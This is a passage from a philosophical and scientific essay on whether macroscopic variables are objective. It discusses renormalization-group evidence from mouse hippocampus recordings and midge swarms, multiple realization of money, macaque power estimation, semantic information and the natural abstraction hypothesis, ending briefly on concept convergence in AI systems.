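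The method distinguished the critical point from a state far above it. But when $\lambda$ was only 10% above its critical value, the variance and the probability of silence still followed power laws with nontrivial exponents. The distribution of the modes was a better indicator here, since it had already returned to a bell curve.

In another of their models, the modes are the misleading part. All the neurons have the same probability of being active, which takes a new random value between 0 and 1 at each moment, and they do not interact. Each neuron has a variance of 1/4 and any two have a covariance of 1/12, so a cluster's variance is

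$$\frac K4+\frac{K(K-1)}{12}.$$

Going from one neuron to two multiplies this by 2.7, which suggests an exponent of 1.4, much as in the first mouse. Going from 128 to 256 multiplies it by almost 4, which suggests 2. Because the exponent changes, there is no power law under the pairing procedure. The distribution from the modes, however, never becomes a bell curve, which is also the case at a critical point.

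Nicoletti and colleagues concluded that these signatures are necessary but not sufficient for criticality, and recommended using both procedures together. They thought the claim about the hippocampus should still hold, because Meshulam and colleagues had used both.

Later the same year, *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems* (Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman, 2020) described a model that passes both tests even though its neurons do not interact. It has 1,024 neurons and ten hidden inputs that drift slowly at random, as an animal's arousal or head position might. Each neuron responds to all ten inputs with its own random weights, and half the neurons are also place cells. The exponents, in the order of the table, were 1.37, 0.84, 0.65 and 0.27. These are close to the mouse values, though the second and third are a little below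 those of all three mice. The distribution from the modes also settled into a shape with a sharp peak and a heavy tail, as in the recordings.

All ten inputs drifted at the same speed, so the scaling in time did not come from a built-in range of timescales. The model needed at least about five inputs to produce scaling, and place fields alone did not produce it. Morrell and colleagues therefore predict that even place cells respond to something besides place.

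This is a serious problem for the claim that a fixed point has been found. In a magnet, a nontrivial fixed point reflects interactions between the spins, but the neurons in this model do not interact. If the model is right, the handful of hidden inputs best summarizes the population and should be called the macroscopic variables, but the pairing procedure never isolates them.

Morales, di Santo and Muñoz (2021) defend the critical interpretation in *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics*. They found nearly the same exponents in different regions of the mouse brain, and attribute them to networks at the edge of instability. If each unit of activity triggers $g$ further units on average, a disturbance grows when $g$ is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. At $g=0.98$, it takes about 50 times as long to fade as it would in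 unconnected cells. Such a network generates slow, widely shared fluctuations by itself.

Universality would predict similar exponents in regions with different wiring, so this agreement is better evidence for a fixed point than a single region could provide. It is not decisive, because slow inputs shared by many regions, such as arousal, might also give them similar exponents.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

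Briguglio, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Place-cell heterogeneity underlies power-laws in hippocampal activity*, found new evidence for place cells as the explanation, which the third control had seemed to rule out. They recorded 700 to 870 hippocampal neurons at a time in four mice running along virtual tracks 40 meters long. On such a long track, cells differ greatly in how many places they respond to. Simulated cells that varied in this way but did not interact reproduced the measured exponents.

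A simplified version of the model shows why variety in field size matters. If identical place fields cover the track evenly, pairing first joins cells with overlapping fields, and the summed activity gets stronger. Once a cluster includes all the cells active at one spot, about 26 in the example, adding more makes its field wider but no stronger. The curve of variance against cluster size therefore bends at that point. When field sizes vary, the bend comes at different cluster sizes for different cells, and the average curve looks like a power law.

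Briguglio and colleagues also found that the exponents changed when they analyzed fewer neurons or a shorter stretch of track, as their model predicted. The exponents of a scale-invariant system should not depend on either, so this is strong evidence against a fixed point in their own recordings. Their model explains the original recordings of Meshulam and colleagues less well, because the place cells simulated in that earlier work were built with all the variety of the measured fields and still failed to scale.

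Nascimento, Castro and Cambrainha (2025), in *The phenomenological renormalization group in neuronal models near criticality*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They simulated two networks of 10,000 neurons with known critical points and analyzed a random 256 neurons from each, since experiments also record from only a small part of the brain. The distribution clearly differed from a bell curve only when the networks were within a few percent of the critical point.

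They also found that a poor choice of bin length can produce a false sign of criticality. Researchers first divide time into bins and record whether each neuron fired in each one. If the bins are too short for a quiet network, nearly every entry is 0, and if they are too long for a busy one, nearly every entry is 1. Either way, the distribution has a sharp peak that resembles criticality. Nascimento and colleagues avoid this by making the bins proportional to the average time between spikes.

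Their result shows that the method is reliable for networks of this kind. But neither network has slow hidden inputs, so the test does not cover the alternative Morrell and colleagues proposed.

A different line of evidence comes from fitting models to recordings and checking whether the fitted model is close to a critical point. Carcamo and Lynn (2026), in *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons*, did this for 146 recordings of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 mouse neurons. Their model is an Ising magnet in which every neuron interacts equally with every other. It has two parameters, a field $h$ and an interaction strength $\lambda$, which they choose to match the average activity $m$ and the total strength of correlations $\chi$. For strongly correlated populations of $N$ neurons,

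$$h\approx\frac{1}{Nm_0}\tanh^{-1}\!\left(\frac{m}{m_0}\right),\qquad m_0=\sqrt{m^2+\chi/N}.$$

The model is critical when $h$ is zero and $\lambda$ is at least 1. The fits to all 146 recordings were close to that line, and they moved closer as Carcamo and Lynn included more neurons.

The formula shows that this would happen in almost any strongly correlated population. With $m=-0.9$ (most neurons silent) and $\chi=10$, $h$ is about −0.0185 for 100 neurons and about −0.0004 for 10,000, although the measured statistics are the same. Carcamo and Lynn present this as good news, because a brain would not need delicate tuning to be near criticality. It also means that we learn little about the brain in particular when a fitted model is close to a critical point. Also, activity jumps at the transition along most of the line, as density does when water boils, whereas power laws like those in the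 mice normally occur at continuous transitions.

The scaling in the original recordings is a real regularity, since it appeared in three mice and vanished when the correlations did. But the evidence does not currently favor a critical network over neurons with shared inputs as the explanation. Researchers have begun to use the exponents as possible medical markers, which can be useful whichever explanation is right. *Early psychosis shows deviations in scaling behaviour within a critical regime* (2026) uses brain scans to compare the exponents between groups of people.

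### A theory of flocks

Physicists who study animal groups have mostly worked in the other direction, starting with a theory that names the variables. In the mid-1990s, John Toner and Yuhai Tu described a flock as a kind of fluid, with a density and an average velocity $\mathbf v$ at each point. They then wrote down the terms that the symmetries of the problem allow. In simplified form, their equation for the velocity is

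$$\partial_t\mathbf v+\lambda(\mathbf v\cdot\nabla)\mathbf v=(a-b|\mathbf v|^2)\,\mathbf v+D\nabla^2\mathbf v-\nabla P+\text{noise}.$$

The term with $a$ and $b$ keeps the birds at a preferred speed, the term with $D$ aligns them with their neighbors, and the pressure $P$ resists crowding. The term with $\lambda$ describes how the flow carries its own velocity along. In an ordinary fluid, $\lambda$ must be 1 because the laws are the same for an observer who drifts with the fluid. Birds fly relative to the air, so $\lambda$ can have any value for them.

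In a two-dimensional magnet whose arrows can rotate freely, random disturbances prevent the whole magnet from pointing one way at any temperature above zero. That term lets a two-dimensional flock keep a common direction, because its members change neighbors as they move and so spread information about direction faster.

Tests of the theory have given mixed results. In *Natural Swarms in 3.99 Dimensions*, Cavagna, Di Carlo and colleagues (2021) note that an experiment with vibrated disks confirmed the predicted exponent for fluctuations in the number of particles in a region. But simulated flocks did not match the exponents Toner and Tu had conjectured, and swimming bacteria did not fit related predictions. Cavagna and colleagues knew of no successful test of an RG prediction on living groups before their own.

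### The dynamic exponent of midge swarms

Male midges gather at dusk in swarms above landmarks such as wet ground or cow dung. A swarm has almost no overall direction, yet changes in the midges' velocities are correlated over distances proportional to the size of the swarm. Cavagna and colleagues measured how the time $\tau$ over which the velocities stay correlated grows with the correlation length $\xi$:

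$$\tau\propto\xi^{z}.$$

In ordinary magnets the dynamic exponent $z$ is about 2, so doubling the correlation length makes fluctuations last four times as long. The exponent is clearly lower in swarms. An earlier paper, *Dynamical renormalization group approach to the collective behaviour of swarms* (2019), gave a measured value near 1 and noted that velocity correlations in swarms initially decay more slowly than they would in a system without inertia.

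Cavagna and colleagues therefore added a variable to the Toner–Tu theory. They call it spin, and it describes how fast a midge's direction is turning. Neighbors change a midge's spin, and the spin then changes its direction, much as a force changes an object's velocity before its position. To make the calculation possible they assumed that the density of the swarm is constant. They also worked just below four dimensions, where the interactions are weak, and extrapolated to three. (Hence the title.) The RG flow has four fixed points:

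| Members propel themselves | Turning has inertia | $z$ in three dimensions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 | Ordinary magnet |
| No | Yes | 1.5 | Superfluid helium |
| Yes | No | 1.73 | Self-propelled particles without inertia |
| Yes | Yes | 1.35 | Midge swarm |

The field data gave $1.37\pm0.11$, and simulations gave $1.35\pm0.04$.

Cavagna and colleagues obtained 1.35 without adjusting any parameter, so comparing it with the measured exponent is a much stricter test than fitting a power law. But they chose the model's ingredients after seeing that swarms have a low exponent and inertia. The data also support including inertia more firmly than including self-propulsion. The model without inertia gives 1.73, more than three standard errors from the measurement, while the model without self-propulsion gives 1.5, only about 1.2 standard errors away.

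The measured value depends on how one fits the data. Bonilla and González-Albaladejo (2026), who favor a rival theory, point out in *Whodunnit?* that ordinary least squares gives $1.16\pm0.12$. The higher figure, 1.37, comes from reduced major axis regression. Least squares assumes that the correlation length is known exactly, but it is measured with error, which flattens the fitted line. Cavagna and colleagues therefore had good reason to change methods, but the close match between 1.35 and 1.37 is partly luck, given how much the choice of method changes the result.

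Bonilla and González-Albaladejo also compare predicted and measured values for exponents that do not involve time. The theory gives 0.748 for the correlation-length exponent $\nu$ and 1.171 for $\gamma$, which describes how the swarm's total correlation grows near the transition. The measured values are $0.35\pm0.1$ and $0.9\pm0.2$, but they assume that the average spacing between midges is equivalent to temperature. The ratio $\gamma/\nu$, which does not depend on that assumption, is 1.6 in the theory and about 2.6 in the data. If the two measurement errors are independent, the error on the measured ratio is about 0.9, so its conflict with the theory is mild.

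The decay of correlations is a bigger problem for the theory, which predicts a single curve for swarms of every size once time is measured in units of $\tau$. The field data follow one curve only at short times. In the rival model, a spring-like force pulls each midge toward the center of the swarm and the motion is chaotic. This model reproduces the agreement at short times, and Bonilla and González-Albaladejo report that its exponents are closer to the measured ones.

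In the theory of Cavagna and colleagues, the exponent also depends on swarm size. Midges probably lose some spin to their surroundings, and this friction is a relevant perturbation that would drive the exponent to 1.73 in an indefinitely large swarm. Real swarms of a few hundred midges are small enough to stay near the frictionless fixed point, where the exponent is 1.35.

### Whether the animals use these variables

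The swarm study is closer to RG's successes in physics than the neuron studies. Its theory used velocity and spin as the variables and then predicted a number that measurements could have contradicted. The hippocampus work grouped neurons by their correlations and measured the exponents from recordings, but no theory predicts that $\beta$ should be 0.88. If premise (5) requires only that RG can describe some living systems at large scales, the swarms give it moderate support. Neither case yet shows that RG identifies the variables that matter to the animals.

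In the mouse, the coarse-grained variables carry information about the animal's position. Fewer than half of the original cells responded to particular places in the corridor, but after several rounds of coarse-graining nearly all the clusters did, although Meshulam and colleagues had not designed the procedure for that. If a cell added up the activity of one cluster, its own activity would therefore indicate roughly where the mouse is. But a computer found the clusters by comparing more than a million pairs of cells over 40 minutes, and none of these studies shows that any cell in the brain adds up the same groups. Briguglio and colleagues say that the procedure has "no direct relation with neural dynamics". The hidden inputs are better candidates for variables that play a role in the animal's behavior. If one of them is arousal, it is a state of the whole animal that affects what it does.

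A midge hears other midges only when they are close, so it can respond to its neighbors' motion but has no obvious way to detect the swarm's correlation length. In laboratory swarms, midges interact weakly with one another but stay tightly bound to the swarm, accelerating toward its center as if attached to it by a spring. The center is also a macroscopic variable, an average over hundreds of positions, and the midges behave as though they respond to it, but the theory that predicted 1.35 does not include it.

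## Kinds defined by function rather than by scale

Many of the kinds that biologists and economists study have no particular scale. A heart is whatever pumps an animal's blood, whether that is four chambers of muscle in a mouse, a long tube in an insect or a machine in a hospital patient. A predator is an animal that lives by killing and eating others, such as a spider or a shark. Philosophers call these functional kinds, because their members do the same thing but need not be made of the same things. Premise (5), that the variables of biology and social life are of the same sort as those of physics, has to hold for these kinds too.

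The best-known example is money. In 1974 the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that people have paid with strings of shell beads, with banknotes and by signing checks, and that these events have no interesting physical property in common. Yet economists' generalizations about payment apply to all of them. Philosophers call this multiple realization, meaning that one property has many physical bases. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* argues that the evidence for it is much weaker than Fodor assumed, especially for mental states, but money is a fairly safe case. *Multiple Realizability, a Causal Perspective* (2020) credits Hilary Putnam with the argument that sciences such as psychology are autonomous because higher-level descriptions capture a generality that physics misses.

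Fodor also found multiple realization puzzling. *Why is there Universal Macro Behavior* quotes him calling it "entirely mysterious" that countless messy interactions among particles should produce any stable large-scale regularities.

### Batterman's answer

The philosopher Robert Batterman thinks that physicists have solved a version of this puzzle. In *Universality and RG Explanations* (2017), he distinguishes the question of why a particular rainbow has the bands it has from the question of why all rainbows have the same pattern, although the drops differ. Answering the first may require describing the drops in that shower, but a list of the drops in every shower would not answer the second.

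The second kind of question arises with fluids near their critical points. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids against temperature, measuring both relative to their values at the critical point, and the data fell on a single curve. Deriving argon's curve from the properties of argon atoms and methane's from those of methane molecules would not explain why the curves agree.

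For Batterman, the key fact is that the law for a magnet's magnetization is stable. A physicist can imagine gradually changing one magnet into another by increasing an extra interaction from 0 to 1. The law keeps its form throughout, apart from changes of units, and RG theory explains this by showing that the extra interaction is irrelevant in the RG sense. Batterman offers this as a model of how systems with different parts can behave alike.

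A defender of premise (5) can extend the argument to money. If magnetization is objective because the microscopic differences between magnets provably do not affect it, then money might be objective because the difference between shells and paper does not affect it either.

### Looking for money's fixed point

The RG explanation needs a space of theories that contains all the realizers, a scale transformation that acts on this space, and a fixed point toward which the realizers flow. Two magnets are points in one space of couplings, so changing the couplings gradually leads from one to the other. A shell and an entry in a bank's database can both be money, but there is no physical intermediate between them. A space of models of trade is a better candidate, but its parameters would already include how readily people accept the medium, along with how durable it is and how easily it divides,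 and acceptance is most of what makes something money.

One could define a scale transformation by grouping people into towns and countries, or payments into yearly totals, but grouping does not produce the similarity between a coin and a banknote. They are already alike in a single purchase, since the baker hands over the same loaf for either, whereas two magnets with different details become alike only after many steps of the transformation. Grouping can even make the material matter more. Gold has to be mined but a government can print notes, and over decades this can make a large difference to prices, so the difference between gold and paper would be relevant in RG terms.

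Gresham's law, Fodor's own example of an economic law, shows the same thing. It holds that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people hoard that one and spend the other. The law applies to many kinds of coins, but it works only because their materials differ.

The fixed point would be a model of trade that does not change under grouping, and models of shell money and bank money would both approach it as the grouping is repeated. Nobody seems to have found such a model. A simpler explanation is that different kinds of money behave alike because people kept using the media of exchange that worked and abandoned the others. Natural selection likewise preserved hearts that pumped well, whatever their structure. This explanation does not apply to argon and methane, which were not selected for the shape of their curves.

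Predators come closer to the physical case. Standard models of predators and prey on a grid have a threshold below which the predators die out. Near this threshold, they have the same critical exponents as the contact process, a simple model of an epidemic. All three parts of the RG explanation exist here. However, the fixed point picks out a class that includes infections as well as predators, and it has little relevance to predators whose numbers are far from the threshold.

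### What the physics explains

Even in physics, agreement between different materials was only part of what needed explaining. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, point out that older theories already predicted this agreement, and more of it than exists. Those theories gave the magnetization an exponent of 1/2 in any number of dimensions, but the true value is 1/8 in two dimensions and about 1/3 in three. RG theory explains why the exponents depend on the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the order parameter and the range of the interactions, but not on other details.

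Explaining money equally well would require identifying which changes would stop something from being money. Economists can name some, such as a loss of durability or of people's confidence that others will accept it. They learned this by studying trade, without using any scale transformation.

Batterman and Margaret Morrison also draw an anti-reductionist conclusion. They argue that the theory of a magnet's atoms cannot fully explain universality, because a critical fixed point has an infinite correlation length and no finite magnet does. Saatsi and Reutlinger grant that physicists need the fixed point but regard it as an instrument for describing real magnets, whose RG flow only passes near it. The exponents depend on the dimension in that a thin film would have different ones. RG theory has no similar calculation of what would happen if the fixed point itself were different.

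They leave open whether the explanation is irreducible in some weaker sense, but doubt that this would make RG special, since explanations that don't involve RG can also be hard to reduce. For example, nobody could walk through old Königsberg crossing each bridge exactly once because of how the bridges connected the parts of the town, and it is hard to see how to put that explanation in terms of the bridges' atoms.

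Franklin agrees that RG best explains universality but argues that the explanation is still reducible. Franklin's earlier article *On the Renormalization Group Explanation of Universality* (2018) holds that only some RG methods explain universality. Block-spin calculations use rules made for particular models, so they do not show why different models agree, whereas methods based on field theory cover many systems at once. If that is right, sorting buyers and sellers into ever larger blocks would not explain why different forms of money behave alike, even if every calculation succeeded.

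Reducibility matters less to premise (4), the claim that macroscopic variables belong to the system. Physicists can explain temperature in terms of molecules, but it is still a property of the gas.

### Autonomy without renormalization

A simpler account of functional kinds uses the philosopher James Woodward's idea of autonomy. A higher-level variable is autonomous for some effect if, once its value is fixed, further differences in the details don't change that effect. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, builds on Woodward's work and stresses that autonomy comes in degrees. Eleanor Knox has argued that a change of variables can itself make new explanations possible.

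Suppose all of a shop's customers offer the right amount, half in cash and half by card. Cash always settles the bill, and cards fail 2% of the time. Knowing which method a customer used then gives only 0.01 bits of information about whether the bill was settled. The payment method is therefore almost irrelevant once the amount is fixed, and showing this doesn't require the renormalization group.

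But the medium of payment is irrelevant only to some effects. To a tax inspector tracing the payment, it may matter more than the amount. Woodward's test therefore makes functional kinds objective only relative to a question. To establish more than this, a defender of premise (5) needs a question that the scientist did not choose. The everyday use of money may provide one, because shopkeepers themselves check the amount and mostly ignore what the money is made of.

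### Monkeys that estimate power

Animals can summarize their own social world in a similar way. Flack (2012), in *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems*, describes how this works in pigtailed macaques:

1. Two monkeys fight repeatedly. The stronger one usually wins, but tiredness or the arrival of an ally can change the result.
2. Once one of them has lost often enough, it begins to bare its teeth silently at the other in peaceful encounters. This signal means that it accepts the lower rank.
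3. Each monkey keeps rough track of how many signals it receives and from how many others. Together these indicate its power, meaning how far the group agrees that it can win fights.
4. It uses its estimate of its power to decide what to do, such as whether to break up a fight between others.

Flack watched a captive group of 84 macaques for 156 hours over 20 weeks in 1998 and analyzed the 48 mature animals. Among 761 pairs that fought, the outcome changed from one fight to the next 292 times. Among 704 pairs that exchanged signals, the direction reversed twice. By these counts, signal reversals were about 135 times rarer per pair than changes in fight outcome (Flack gives about 165). A single signal also predicted future fights better than a single past fight did.

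The signals may be less stable than they appear from these numbers. Flack chose a period in which no reversal had changed any animal's power score, so some of the measured stability comes from that choice.

*A Family of Algorithms for Computing Consensus about Node State from Network Data* (Brush, Krakauer and Flack, 2013) compared seven formulas for power, using data on about 1,000 fights in the same group. The most successful formula multiplies the number of signals an animal receives by the number of animals that send them, so twenty signals score 200 if they come from ten animals and 20 if they come from one. This score accounted for 87% of the variation in how often fighters asked an animal for support, and for 78% of the variation in how much aggression it met when it intervened.

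Three of the other formulas did nearly as well, including one that gives more weight to signals from animals who themselves receive many. Counting only the number of senders did much worse, at 41% on both measures. A good measure of power therefore needs more than the number of senders, but the data do not determine which of these formulas the monkeys use, if any. The fit also depends heavily on a few very powerful animals.

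Those animals police the group by stepping into others' fights. When researchers temporarily stopped them, social interactions became more burdensome and the group more cliquish. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Nature Solves Problems Through Computation* (2017), the group became "fractured and chaotic". The experiment shows that policing matters, but it does not show that the other monkeys keep a running estimate of power.

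Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, uses the term endogenous coarse-graining for cases where members of a system estimate its group properties themselves. When members adjust their behavior to their estimates of a group property, Flack calls this downward causation. It is weak if only a few members do so, and strong if nearly all do, their estimates largely agree, and the property changes slowly, resists small disturbances and helps predict what happens next.

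The monkey study is the best support so far for extending objectivity to social variables. In the hippocampus study, a computer formed the clusters, and nobody knew whether any cell used them. Here the monkeys' own behavior appears to depend on the summary of power, so a scientist with no interest in power would still need it to predict what they do. The monkeys, rather than the scientist, raise the question of who would win a fight. The summary also doesn't require blocks or a buffer.

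However, the evidence comes mostly from one captive group, and nobody yet knows how the monkeys make their estimates. Flack also leaves open how accurate an estimate must be to be good enough. Members of a group might agree on a summary that reflects little outside their own interactions. Flack compares power to a stock price, which is only loosely tied to the value of the firm.

### Information that a system needs to persist

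Macaques have brains and can compare rivals. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a definition of meaningful information that applies to any physical system, even a rock. Roughly, it is the information about its surroundings that a system needs in order to persist. The definition works as follows:

1. Divide the world into a system $X$ and an environment $Y$. Choose the probabilities of their starting states and a period $\tau$.
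2. Choose a viability function $V$, which measures how well the system has persisted at the end of that period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use minus the entropy of the system's state, because an organism can stay alive only in a tiny fraction of the states its atoms could be in.
3. Blur what the system knows about its environment. A coarse-graining $\phi$ puts the environment's states into groups, and the system loses any information that distinguishes states within a group.
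4. Let the system run with this reduced information, and call the resulting viability $V_\phi$.

The amount of meaningful information is the least that the system can keep without any change in viability:

$$\mathcal S=\min_{\phi}\; I\big(X_0;\phi(Y_0)\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad V_\phi=V,$$

where $X_0$ and $Y_0$ are the starting states.

In their example, food lies in one of five places in a row, each equally likely. An agent starts in the middle knowing exactly where the food is, which takes 2.32 bits. It can eat food up to one place away, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the far left, in one of the three central places or at the far right. That takes 1.37 bits, and the other 0.95 bits are meaningless to it.

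A bird that has stored food for the winter may starve if it is moved to an unfamiliar forest, because it no longer knows where to find food. Moving rocks to different fields hardly affects how fast they crumble, because their persistence doesn't depend on information about their surroundings.

The grouping $\phi$ is a macroscopic variable of the environment, selected by its effect on the system's persistence. Persistence plays the role here that distant spins play in RSMI, and the selection does not depend on whether the scientist cares about food.

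In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a simulated forager that burns fuel as it moves and must find food to refuel. They added noise to the direction in which it sensed food, running 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. The forager's expected lifetime hardly changed until the noise passed a threshold, then fell sharply.

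A threshold makes sense geometrically. If a forager can detect food from ten times as far away as it can reach, any heading within about 6 degrees of the right one will bring the food within reach. Specifying the direction that precisely takes about 5 bits, and more precision would not help the forager reach the food.

### What counts as the system, and as persisting

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function. Sowinski and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, call viability endogenous, meaning that it comes from within the system. The forager's dynamics do determine how long it lives, but the researchers chose expected lifetime as the measure of viability. They report similar results with other measures.

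For some animals, the definition of viability can determine whether information is harmful or valuable. A Pacific salmon uses its memory of its home stream to return there, spawns and dies. That memory may well be harmful if viability means a long life, but it is among the most valuable information the salmon has if viability means having descendants. Kolchinsky and Wolpert themselves point out a different problem with using entropy as the measure. A human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so entropy alone does not determine whether a system has remained the same thing.

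The value of information also depends on the boundary between system and environment. A honeybee that detects a bear at the hive may sting it and die. The information has negative value if the system is the bee, whose life it shortens, and positive value if the system is the colony, which it helps survive. The value also depends on the period, since information about food makes no difference to survival if the period is an hour, which is too short for starvation.

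Even after these choices, two different groupings may satisfy the definition equally well. For example, if an agent knows of two equally good sources of food and has time to reach only one, information about either is enough.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making some of these choices less arbitrary by searching for the boundary, period and starting probabilities that maximize the value or amount of meaningful information. Such a search might also detect agents automatically. They leave open which quantity to maximize, and that choice might determine whether the search picks out the bee or the colony.

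## Social variables and the objects of human values

Hearts and money have clear functions, but much of what people value, such as welfare, consent, fairness, a friend or a language, is harder to define by what it does. Premise (5) has to hold for these too if it is to apply to human values in general. The most developed argument for the premise is the natural abstraction hypothesis.

Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* starts from the observation that a small summary of one part of the world usually contains everything about it that is relevant far away. For example, a landlord in another city will notice if a tenant loses a job, but not if the tenant rearranges the papers on a desk. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same ones. The existence of small summaries does not imply that minds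 will agree on them, since two minds might each keep a few quantities but choose different ones.

### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell use natural latents to work out when agreement between minds is guaranteed. A latent is a variable that an agent uses to explain its observations, such as the bias of a coin. Split the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

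- Mediation: given $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything they share.
- Redundancy: either part alone determines $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends only the green ones to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. Anyone can see the green lines in either picture, so redundancy holds. Given the green lines, the purple lines in one picture carry no information about those in the other, so mediation holds too.

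The translation theorem is about two agents who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, agree on how to divide the observations, and each use a latent that satisfies mediation. The first agent can be certain that its latent is a function of the second agent's, whatever that may be, if and only if the first agent's latent is natural. The proof is short:

1. Suppose $\Lambda$ is natural, and let $M$ be the second agent's latent.
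2. Given $M$, the two parts are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too.
3. But $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so $M$ determines $\Lambda$.
4. For the converse, the second agent could use $X_1$ itself as its latent, or $X_2$, because either one satisfies mediation. If $\Lambda$ is a function of every latent the second agent might use, it must be a function of each part alone, which is redundancy.

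The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, noting which side came up more often, and then flipping it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that any latent that makes the batches independent, such as the coin's bias, leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this on average.

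None of this guarantees that a natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if the two parts share some quantity without error and are otherwise independent. (Wentworth and Lorell have also proved that if a looser kind of natural latent exists, one that allows some randomness, then a deterministic one exists too.)

### Welfare, fairness and language

Suppose a person's welfare is equally likely to be good or bad. How they seem at work and how they seem at home each match their welfare with probability 0.9, and the two are independent given their welfare. Mediation therefore holds exactly, but redundancy fails because seeing the person at work leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about their welfare.

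No other variable meets both conditions exactly. All four combinations of work and home can occur, so no quantity that varies can be determined without error from each of them separately. They also agree 82% of the time, so they are not independent. An agent whose only concept is "how this person seems at work" can make the same predictions about work and home as an agent with a concept of welfare, but cannot reconstruct that concept.

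A defender can reply that a single observation is too little evidence. If the errors are independent from day to day, observing someone at work for eleven days leaves less than 0.004 bits of uncertainty. But if the person is lastingly content at work and miserable at home, more days only make that difference clearer, and observers still have to decide how much each part of life counts toward welfare.

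Fairness is a relation between parts, like the parities of the toric code, and it can fail both the redundancy and mediation conditions. Suppose two children each receive a large or a small slice of cake, independently and with equal probability, and the division is fair if the slices are the same size. The size of one slice gives no information about whether the division is fair, so redundancy fails. Mediation also fails, because in a fair division the size of each slice determines the size of the other.

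A parent's tendency to divide cakes fairly may be a natural latent even if a fair division is not. The first 500 cakes and the next 500 give nearly the same estimate of that tendency, and the two batches are independent given the tendency.

Of these examples, a language probably comes closest to meeting the conditions. Large samples of speech from two groups of people in one town reveal the same grammar, and the samples have little in common beyond the language. But in some regions speech changes gradually from village to village, so neighbors understand one another but people at opposite ends of the region do not. The speech there does not determine where one language ends and the next begins, and people often use national borders instead.

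### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem takes the division of the world into parts as given. Suppose the moods of two partners follow bell curves of equal width with a correlation of 0.9. Their moods then share 1.2 bits of information. But we can also describe the couple by the average of their moods and the difference between them, and these two numbers share no information. Defenders reply that physics favors variables tied to one place, here each person's mood. Location works for dividing a couple into parts, but it is a poor guide to the parts of a company with staff on three continents.

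Information theory also ignores how much computation a task takes. Some ways of scrambling a text are easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse, even though the scrambled text contains all the original information. The theorem guarantees that a translation between concepts exists, but not that anyone could compute it. Defenders agree that a full theory has to cover how minds encode their concepts.

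Another objection is that Wentworth's early results described the information that survives at unlimited distance, but a gear's speed matters across a room and not across a galaxy. Similarly, a friendship matters a great deal for decades and hardly at all after a thousand years. The newer theorem answers much of this objection because it allows for approximation and does not need unlimited distance, though whoever applies it must still choose the distance.

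Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, argues that an abstraction is good only relative to the queries people make of it. To measure how badly a summary $a$ performs, Millidge fills in everything it omits with the most uncertain distribution that is consistent with it, $\tilde P_a$, then compares the answers with those from the true distribution $P$:

$$L=\sum_Q p(Q)\,D\big[Q(P)\,\|\,Q(\tilde P_a)\big].$$

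Here $p(Q)$ is the weight of query $Q$, and $D$ is a measure of difference that is zero when the two answers agree.

Suppose welfare can be 0, 5 or 10, everyone in a town is at 5, and we summarize the town by its average. The most uncertain distribution with an average of 5 puts a third of the people at each level. This distribution gives the correct average but wrongly implies that a third of the town is at 0, an error of 0.58 bits on a query about whether a randomly chosen person is that badly off. The average is therefore a perfect summary for someone who cares only about total welfare, but a poor one for someone who worries about the worst off.

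Millidge also partly defends natural abstractions. Random processes preserve some kinds of information and destroy others, so a few summaries should be useful for many different queries. For instance, sums of many small independent effects tend toward a bell curve, which two numbers describe completely. Millidge offers this as an intuitive argument, not a proof. By this argument, agreement is likely where many queries have the same best summary, but people who disagree about fairness may have queries that require different summaries.

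### Agreement among AI systems

As evidence for convergence, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, that neural networks contain features people can interpret, and that researchers can successfully merge separately trained networks.

A 2026 essay, *An Ontology of Representations*, suggests instead that AI systems may agree because they share human-scale data, in the form of photographs that people chose to take and texts that people chose to write. Differently designed networks learn similar edge detectors, but these are close to the mathematically best way to encode a small patch of a photograph. There is less evidence of such similarity for concepts such as "dog". Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also designed those instruments and decided where to point them.

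One reader of *An Ontology of Representations* replied with experiments on a network that learns which things occur close together in time. Shuffling the order of events removed 95% of the signal, so the network was using that order. The same kind of signal worked for text and gene expression, and in one comparison it raised a standard score from 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, to 0.90. The network's concepts applied to new novels only when its training text was too large to memorize. These results suggest that shared human data is not the whole explanation. But a method that works in two fields is weak evidence that different minds will share a concept of fairness.

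Learning from human data may be enough for AI systems to understand human concepts, but premise (5) requires more, because minds that learned from very different data might not find the same variables.

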